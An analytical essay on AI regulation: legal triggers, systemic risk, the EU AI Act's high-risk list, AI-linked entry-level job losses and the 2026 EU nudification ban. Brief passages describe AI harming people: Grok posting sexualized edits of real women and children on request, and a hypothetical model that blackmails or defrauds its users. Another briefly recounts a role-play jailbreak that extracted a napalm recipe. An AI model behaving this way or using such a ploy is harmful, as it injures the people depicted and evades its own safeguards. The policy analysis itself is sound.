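# Classifying AI risk by application, and the systemic and capability-driven harms it can miss

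## How AI laws decide what to regulate, and three kinds of harm that test them

Hardly any of the laws that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence apply to all AI. Legislators have usually regulated it by application, so a system comes under the law if its purpose is hiring, lending, policing or another activity they consider sensitive. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants may use the same techniques, but legislators have wanted rules for the ranking program and few or none for the filter.

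Some harms are not tied to any one application, though. Some come from millions of people using the same tool, or from AI systems acting on one another. Others arise because a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products) has abilities that are dangerous whichever product it is in. Whether a law organized by application can cover these harms depends on what makes the law apply and what duties it then imposes.

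### Triggers and duties

The condition that brings a legal duty into force is the law's trigger. It can be a fact about a system, a model or a company. Without a trigger, a law would impose the same duties on a student's spreadsheet macro and a bank's lending model. Lawmakers decide separately what those duties are, such as testing, record-keeping or reporting accidents to a regulator. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that an American law on the most advanced AI should apply to any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on developing it. They leave open whether such a company should face light or strict requirements.

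*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the trigger and the duty in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Under Article 33, the trigger is an average of 45 million or more monthly users in the Union. Article 34 requires platforms that meet it to assess risks in four broad categories: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and a last group that includes gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. A platform with 40 million users owes no such assessment, while one with 50 million must do the assessment but may still leave a harm unexamined if it fits none of the four categories.

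### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | The duty applies because | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use-based | someone sells or uses the system for a certain purpose | The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI in the sensitive areas that its Annex III lists, employment among them |
| Compute-based | training the model took more than a set amount of computation | The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP |
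| Capability-based | tests show, or developers expect, that the model can do certain things | Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act singles out models in which technical evaluation finds high-impact capabilities |
| Reach-based | the service has more than a set number of users | The Digital Services Act's 45 million monthly users |

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and 10^25 of them is ten trillion trillion.

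AI laws first classified systems by use because product-safety law already worked that way. A wrist sensor, for example, is a medical device if its maker sells it to detect heart disease, but may be an ordinary gadget if sold to joggers. Hacker and colleagues note that the AI Act has its roots in this tradition. Classifying by use also lets governments rely on rules and agencies they already have. In the United States, health-privacy law can govern AI for patient care, and discrimination law can govern software that filters résumés, according to a 2024 review by Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group. The group also warned of gaps where a new use fits no existing category, and of trouble with large language models, which work in many domains at once.

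Legislators who regulate AI by use have to foresee which uses matter, and if they write broadly to be safe, the law can cover a very wide range of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to services or employment. On their reading, a business that posted a job advertisement on social media might have had to complete an assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the post.

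Training compute, another trigger, is easy to state as a number but is only a proxy for danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No research had tied that figure to catastrophic risk; supporters wanted a threshold that would cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but object that this one became outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, released around the time of the veto, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold because much of its strength came from new training methods and extra computation when answering.

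A capability trigger directly targets what legislators are worried about instead of relying on a proxy. However, it depends on tests whose meaning experts still disagree about. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new obligations. Counting users is simpler than measuring abilities, but the number of users doesn't indicate what a small service might do.

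### Aggregate, interaction and capability-driven harm

Aggregate harm is small or invisible in each use but large in total. A chatbot that gets one person's birthday wrong does little harm. But if chatbots give plausible false answers to a large share of a population, people may stop trusting any source of information, including courts and newspapers. An inspector who reviewed the conversations one at a time might not find any that were serious enough to justify a fine.

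Interaction harm occurs only when several systems or users act on one another or share the same flaw. If many investment firms use trading models trained on similar data, each model may be sound by itself, but in a crisis they may all sell at once and make prices fall further. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another case, in which a single company has a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has been exposed to restricted data on biological threats. Together, they could be dangerous in a way that neither is alone, and a regulator who assessed each model separately could approve both.

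Capability-driven harm is harm that a model's abilities make possible, whatever product contains the model. The standard example is help with a cyberattack. The model has the same ability whether a company sells it as a coding assistant or a homework tutor. A use-based rule takes effect late, because the ability forms during training, before anyone puts the model to use. The people who later use the model have little means of detecting the problem and may also be its victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a rule for users makes little sense when the danger is a system that might blackmail or defraud them.

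These kinds of harm overlap. A model's skill at persuasion, for example, is a capability, and its effect on an election would come from many conversations combined.

### "Systemic risk", a term from finance

Systemic harm is aggregate or interaction harm that damages a market, an institution or society as a whole. The idea comes from banking. In the 1930s the failure of local banks set off runs on others, and economists who later studied those runs wanted a term for the danger that one failure would bring down the rest. The idea entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, which central banks commissioned on the netting of payments between banks. In 1998 the EU adopted a directive to stop trouble in payment and securities settlement from spreading. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual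 parts". After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz emphasized how one event sets off a series of losses that pass from institution to institution. The EU wrote its own definition into the law that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system.

European legislators then carried the term into digital law. The Digital Services Act lists systemic risks without defining the term, while the AI Act defines it narrowly, to cover only risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues think this narrowing is a mistake, because in finance the danger came from the connections between institutions rather than the sophistication of any one of them. The history supports them on this point. A small bank can start a run, and an older model that thousands of companies have built into their products can spread an error.

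They offer a broader account with four criteria, which they draw from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

- **Scale and scope.** The harm affects a large part of a system, and not only a few people in it.
- **Collective harm.** The damage exceeds the sum of individual losses, as when an institution stops doing its job.
- **Irreversibility.** Some of the damage may be impossible to undo.
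- **Complexity.** Connections between the parts let a failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

False answers from chatbots show how the criteria work. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This seriously harmed him, but in the authors' view such cases are not systemic if they remain exceptional. The harm is systemic when falsehoods are so widespread that they erode public trust, even if each one is trivial.

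Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. At the single-model level, one model underlies hundreds of applications, so a bias in it appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the multi-model level, different models fail together, as in the trading example. Model-platform risk comes from feedback. For example, a recommendation algorithm that favors whatever holds attention can split users into groups that hear only their own side. Model-institution risk arises when a public body or financial firm builds AI into important decisions. If police patrol where a model trained on old arrest records predicts crime, they may entrench the bias in those records.

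The criteria are qualitative, and the authors apply them generously. They conclude that all three harms they test (large-scale discrimination, false output and environmental damage) can qualify, which leaves some doubt about how much the framework would exclude beyond isolated incidents. They also report a constitutional objection from another scholar, Palumbo, that the vagueness of "systemic risk" in digital law gives officials a good deal of political discretion, whereas financial regulators work with fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators. The framework is more useful for tracing how a harm spreads than for deciding when a regulator should step in.

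### A worked example: the people nobody hired

The American job market in 2026 may be a case of large-scale aggregate harm. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labor markets. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the whole economy it had barely changed.

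The shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of it. RAISE US is also, in a sense, an interested party. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded the nonprofit to help workers adapt to AI. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

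*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, supplied by ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. It sorts occupations into fifths by "exposure", a score for how far a language model could do an occupation's tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, where November 2022 is 100). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

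Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the change came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures. The economists also did not find widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%, against 6% for the whole sample. This contrasts with the fall in white-collar employment that Burning Glass counted, but the two studies group occupations differently, and the payroll sample includes only firms present throughout the period, which probably tilts it toward growth.

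In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. Several things point to AI: the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

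However, the gap shrinks once the economists account for education. That could mean something other than AI is hurting graduates' occupations, or it could reflect how AI affects those jobs, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Critics attacked the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and in the 2026 revision the economists concede a good deal about their method. The evidence on cause is mixed. Hiring of young people for exposed occupations appears to have slowed, at least in the firms ADP serves, and AI plausibly contributed, but nobody has measured how much.

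Even if AI is the main cause, a rule on hiring software would not cover this harm, although it occurs in hiring. An insurer might give its claims staff a chatbot and not replace two people who leave, or a software company might take on three trainees where it used to take ten. Each decision is lawful and perhaps sensible. The rule would not apply to the jobs that disappeared, because there was no vacancy to apply for and so no applicant for an algorithm to turn down.

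The harm is also hard to place in the framework of Hacker and colleagues. It may meet their criteria, because it is large and a generation that misses its first years of experience may not recover them. But the risks they place at each level mostly begin with a flaw, such as a biased output or a failure that spreads, whereas here every tool may be working as its maker intended.

### Not covered, and covered but not assessed

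A rule can miss a harm in two ways. If its trigger never applies, the harm is not covered. If the trigger applies but the duties do not extend to that harm, the harm is covered but not assessed.

The insurer's chatbot illustrates both. It drafts letters and summarizes claims files, which would not normally put it among the AI Act's high-risk uses, so the use-based rules do not cover the loss of junior jobs. The model inside the chatbot may well have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, in which case its developer must manage systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for such developers specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Lost entry-level jobs are not on the list. They are covered by the developer's duty to consider wider risks to society, but for practical purposes they are not assessed.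 A developer could choose to study employment under that heading, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this route will reliably bring in even discrimination or environmental damage.

The remedy depends on why the law misses the harm. If a harm is not covered, legislators have to change the trigger or add another. If it is covered but not assessed, widening the trigger would not help. A lower compute threshold, for example, would bring in more developers, but none of them would have to examine hiring. Some gaps may not need an AI rule. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A government could do that without deciding which AI system, if any, had left a particular graduate without a job.

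## The European Union's list of high-risk uses, and the arrival of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" systems are a clear example of a use-based trigger. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, wrote the first version in 2021, before most people had used a general-purpose model. Lawmakers and regulators have had trouble fitting such models into the Act ever since.

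### How a system becomes high-risk

A product can be classed as high-risk only if it is an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A payroll program that only follows rules a person wrote falls outside the definition.

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body has to check the product before sale. Amendments in July 2026 clarified what a safety component is. A program that only shortens the wait for a lift is not one, unless its failure would endanger people.

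The other route is Annex III, a list of 25 uses in eight areas. The table gives one use from each area, based on the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

| Area | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognizing people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding who gets into a school or course |
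| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Influencing how people vote |

The list covers only specific uses within each area. A program that draws up school timetables is used in education, but it does not admit, place, grade or monitor students, so it is not on the list.

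Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. This applies where the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of tools that find duplicate records or polish language. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Providers decide themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning, register the system and show the documentation to any authority that asks.

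Nearly every entry in Annex III depends on what a system is "intended" to do. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. A provider therefore writes much of the evidence used to decide which rules it must follow.

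### Duties for one system at a time

The provider of a program that screens CVs, for example, has to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, looking for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The training data has to suit the people the program will assess. The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give employers enough information to interpret the scores. A person must be able to oversee the program, and it must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

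A system's intended purpose affects what these duties require. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, a working paper by a legal scholar and a computer scientist, Boine and Rolnick (2023) found that throughout the early drafts, purpose determined which tests were adequate, how accurate a system had to be and how long the provider had to keep its logs. A hiring tool might need to be more accurate than an app that recognizes songs. They compare this with the rules for geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground, which must meet one European standard if they are for roads and another if they are for dams. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission confirms that intended purpose still matters for judging compliance as well as for classification.

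This works reasonably well for one screening program and a known group of applicants. The provider can check whether the program turns away more women than men, and correct it. But the requirements start from a single system, and the provider does not have to work out how the job market changes when hundreds of employers buy the same program. Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale, does include interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but the monitoring still starts with the provider's own product.

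### A proposal with no place for general-purpose models

The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. In between, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model not built for any particular purpose, and the proposal had no category for it.

Boine and Rolnick trace this to the public debates of the preceding years. One of the few concrete harms in the white paper was racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. The best-known example was COMPAS, a tool used by American courts that was little more than a statistical formula with about six inputs. Boine and Rolnick argue that cases like this gave officials a narrow picture of harm as something that depends on the setting in which a system is used, affects individuals and comes from bad data.

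Much of the behavior of general-purpose models does not fit that description. ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement, and the harm did not depend on anyone using it in a sensitive setting. Researchers who reversed the safety goal of a drug-discovery model got it to suggest 40,000 possible chemical weapons, although there was nothing wrong with its data. That model was specialized, so this example is better evidence about the role of data than about general-purpose models. Another group used a language model to reproduce COMPAS's predictions, so a general model could do work on the high-risk list even though nobody had built it for that purpose.

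Boine and Rolnick also argued that developers of general-purpose models could not comply even if they tried. The duties assume that a company chooses a purpose and then designs a system for it. A geotextile maker can adapt its fabric to roads or dams, but a model developer cannot collect representative data for every population a customer may one day want to assess. Passing the duties to customers would not help much, because many are schools, emergency services and local authorities that lack the training data and expertise. Boine and Rolnick thought that few of these customers would be able to do the work, and that they might ignore the rules or avoid the models instead. Their argument relied partly on the expectation that most models would need further training before they were accurate enough for a specialized task. That is less often true in 2026, though local authorities probably have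 no better access to training data than they did then.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, changed its position twice. Under its draft of November 2021, releasing a general-purpose system would trigger no duties, because such systems had no intended purpose. Anyone who put one to a high-risk use would count as its provider. A new draft in May 2022 required developers to meet most of the high-risk requirements unless they had "explicitly excluded" high-risk uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick thought developers would simply have written in that exclusion. Five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council had settled on imposing some duties later, once the Commission had worked out how they should apply.

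In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its own version of the AI Act, which placed duties on developers of "foundation models" whatever their use, including an obligation to reduce foreseeable risks to democracy and the environment. The final Act, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

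A model here is the trained component, and a system is the product that a company builds around it. Two sets of rules can therefore apply to a chatbot, one for its model and another for the use its provider intends. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties to manage "systemic risk".

### What the Commission can add to the list

The Commission must review the list in Annex III every year, and Article 7 allows it to add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that is quicker than passing a new law. The system must be for use in one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of systems already listed. The Commission could consider adding AI tutors, for example, because education is a listed area. A companion chatbot that lonely people come to depend on belongs to none of the eight. Article 7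 does not let the Commission create a ninth area, so the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add one.

The boundaries of the areas are not always clear. The Parliament's 2023 text would have added AI used by the largest social media platforms, but the final list leaves it out. To add it now, the Commission would have to argue that ranking posts belongs under "democratic processes".

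Under Article 7, the Commission must consider how widely people use a system and whether it could harm many of them at once. But it can act on this only if the system is for use in a listed area. Article 7 would not help with the insurer's chatbot in the previous section, because it is not a tool for recruiting or managing workers. Ebers doubts that the Commission can keep even the existing areas up to date, given how fast the technology changes.

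### One chatbot, three descriptions

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model and sells it to recruiters for ranking applicants. Annex III lists both filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Ranking people by their work history is almost certainly profiling, which rules out the exemption. This holds even if a recruiter reviews every recommendation, because the law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification, since it does not change what the system is for.

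If the company sells the same chatbot as an assistant for any office task, and its documents never mention hiring, the chatbot is not high-risk on a narrow reading of intended purpose. The European Commission took a broader view in its draft of May 19, 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, wrote that this changes some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from the draft's 130-plus pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

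The Commission's reading can be challenged because the Act keeps foreseeable misuse separate from intended purpose, while the draft guidelines make foreseeability part of the test for what a provider intends. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

In the third version, the company sells the general assistant but forbids its use in hiring. Under the draft, the assistant stays out of the high-risk category if this ban is clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the company's website shows a recruiter using the assistant to choose candidates.

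An employer might ignore a provider's genuine exclusion of high-risk uses. Under Article 25, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to document and test a product built on a model it did not train. It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes twenty CVs into a chat window has modified the system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

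The Act required the Commission to issue its classification guidelines by February 2, 2026, but the draft appeared more than three months after that deadline. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that consultation would run until July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so as of early December.

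### Whether the draft closes the gap

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Act's advisory forum, summarizes an opposing argument by large model developers. They object that almost any general-purpose model can rank job applicants, so the draft would make nearly all of these models high-risk and defeat the purpose of a separate category. Dantas replies that being able to do a task does not make a system high-risk under the draft. Dantas argues that providers can avoid the classification by genuinely limiting the task, and that they already know how because they train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons.

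The comparison makes exclusion look easier than it is. Dantas states that nobody can get bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT, but Boine and Rolnick describe a user who got a napalm recipe by pretending to miss a grandmother who had been a chemical engineer. Hiring uses may be harder to block than napalm recipes, because a request to compare five documents looks much the same whether they are CVs or quotes from suppliers. A strict filter could also block people who want help with their own CVs.

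For the uses in Annex III, the 2026 draft probably narrows the gap. Under the Council's clause of May 2022, a developer could have avoided the high-risk rules with one sentence in the instructions. Under the draft, that sentence has to match the advertising. But the test still depends mainly on how the provider describes its product. For general-purpose systems, it does not depend on how many recruiters actually use the assistant to screen applicants, and the provider does not have to find out. A company could remove hiring from all its brochures and lose few customers, while recruiters kept using the assistant as before. To that extent, providers could still avoid the rules through the wording of their terms of service and sales material, though regulators would at least be able to check one against the other.

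A company could instead accept that its assistant is high-risk. It would then have to manage risks and show suitable accuracy for many different uses at once, which is the problem Boine and Rolnick described. Dantas suggests that providers could comply only for the high-risk parts of a product, or build a version that blocks high-risk uses. Either way, the classification would not require the provider to examine harms outside the list, such as help with cyberattacks.

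According to the AI governance company Enzai, the draft also treats several AI systems within a larger one as a single system for classification. This includes agents that coordinate their actions, as long as they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. An employer could not avoid the rules by dividing a CV screener into harmless-looking modules. Trading agents that belong to rival firms and have no common purpose would still be classified separately.

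### The objection that the Act is not risk-based enough

Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, objects to the AI Act's general-purpose category. In Ebers's view, a truly risk-based law considers how likely and how severe the harm from a particular application is, and stays neutral about the underlying technology. General-purpose models have no fixed application, so the likelihood and severity of harm are hard to estimate. The Act relies instead on systemic risk, which concerns effects on the EU market or on society as a whole. Ebers argues that this leaves developers without guidance on what to look for.

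Ebers also criticizes the high-risk list. A tool that finds duplicate records may need to claim an exemption because of the sector it is used in, while a robot that chats with elderly people in care may face few rules if it is not a medical device. Neither the Act nor the documents published with it explain how lawmakers chose the eight areas, and the Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers would prefer regulators to assess risks case by case and weigh them against benefits. The Commission could partly do this through guidelines and delegated acts, without a new law.

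Ebers acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and describes the research as independent. Ebers wrote before the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models named four systemic risks that developers should examine, so the complaint about missing guidance is now somewhat weaker. The point about probability is stronger, but it also applies to Annex III. Ebers accepts that violations of fundamental rights are hard to measure in degrees, and protecting those rights is one of the main reasons for the list.

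If regulators looked only at applications, they would have to assess the same dangerous ability again in every product built on a model, or rely on each product's provider to notice it.

### The high-risk duties postponed

None of the three versions of the chatbot has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The Act originally applied them from August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. It also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to the Act.

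The standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements an engineer can test. The European Parliament briefing records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

The chapter on general-purpose models, which was missing from the 2021 proposal, has applied since August 2, 2025. An employer in December 2026 can therefore buy a CV screener built on a model already subject to the Act, a year before the Act's high-risk duties apply to the screening. Until then, applicants who believe the screening was unfair have to rely mainly on discrimination and data-protection law.

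## The Grok images and the European ban on "nudification" systems

Critics of use-based rules say that a list of uses goes out of date, and defenders usually reply that legislators can amend it. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress real women and children in photographs. The resulting ban on "nudification" systems took effect on December 2, 2026.

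### The images and how researchers counted them

On December 29, 2025, the social network X, which xAI owned, gave users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to The Independent. Users could ask Grok's public X account to put the woman in a photo into a bikini, and the account posted the result publicly. Requests surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

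The Times ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to classify whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The reporters conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 8. It classified 12,995 as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In the sample, 101 images appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

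The Center's total is higher partly because it included men and children. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it could not tell who had consented because it did not look at the original photos or the prompts. The total would therefore include a woman who asked for a bikini picture of herself. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and chance alone could move it by four or five thousand either way. The Center is also not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. But the Times used its own data and also found well over a million images.

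X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ) and announced around January 14 that nobody could use Grok's X account to edit images to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

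Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and by late January governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. The law firm Paul, Weiss also lists formal investigations by the European Commission, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and two British regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. The European Commission had not decided its case by early December.

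### What the platform added

People were making sexual deepfakes long before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more images in under two weeks, though the numbers are not directly comparable because a video takes more work than an edited photo.

The ability to alter a photo so that someone appears undressed was much the same, but X put the photos, the tool and the audience in one place. Users didn't have to find a specialist forum or learn to use its software, and the woman in the picture could come across the altered image in her own feed. Each public post probably also showed other users what they could ask for. X's head of product said on January 6 that the site had just seen the highest engagement in its history, although he did not mention the images.

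xAI had few people working on the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By one estimate the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### Why the existing EU rules did not stop it

Grok's image tool was not high-risk under the AI Act because it was not part of a regulated product and making pictures for the general public falls outside the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission can add uses only within those areas, so it could not have added this one. Listing it would have made no difference in January 2026 anyway, since the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August.

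Article 5 of the Act, a separate list of practices that the EU bans outright, had applied since February 2025 but did not mention nudification. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated images in a machine-readable way, but those with systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains. A hidden mark would also have done little for the woman in the picture, because her friends and colleagues may have known that it was fake.

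The Digital Services Act did apply, because X has enough users that it must assess its risks, including those related to gender-based violence and the protection of minors. But Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. After studying the legal and technical ties between the two services, Vergnolle concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

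### What the new ban prohibits

The European Parliament and Council added two points to Article 5. Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

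A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with an app that advertises undressing. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

Grok would come under the second situation. A company cannot avoid it by forbidding nudification in its terms of service, because the test takes foreseeable misuse into account. This departs from Annex III, which classifies systems by their intended purpose. Legislators amended a list of uses, but to cover a general-purpose tool they had to write a condition that depends partly on what the system can do.

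The recitals (the explanatory part) of the same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describe the safeguards. They include removing harmful material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report to them. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system. This matters for open-source developers, who cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, had warned in April that a ban could have side effects for open-source AI. The final text is close to its request that the ban apply only to systems without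 adequate safeguards.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency may keep using an image generator with poor safeguards as long as its own use is lawful. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore dealt with under criminal law, while the AI Act binds the company that supplied the tool.

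The ban does not cover realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden, unless they show sexually explicit activity. Many of the January images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and neither of the headline counts separates these from nudes. Part of what caused the outcry, perhaps a large part, would therefore fall outside point (ba) even today. Legislators had reasons for this limit. The recitals mention freedom of expression and "try-on" applications, and a shop that lets customers see themselves in a swimsuit is hard to distinguish in law from a stranger who makes the same kind of image of them, except by consent. But consent is already part of the test for nudes, so legislators could have written a wider ban.

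### Counting the months

EU negotiators agreed on the ban on May 7, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease AI Red Tape* (2026), and the Parliament approved it in June. The law entered into force on July 27, and the ban has applied since December 2, just over eleven months after X introduced the editing feature.

This is fast for the EU, whose AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. But legislators happened to be working on the Digital Omnibus already. The EU's data-protection authorities delivered their opinion on that bill on January 20, two days before the Times published its count. Adding a clause to a bill in progress is much quicker than starting a new one, so without the Omnibus the ban might well have taken longer.

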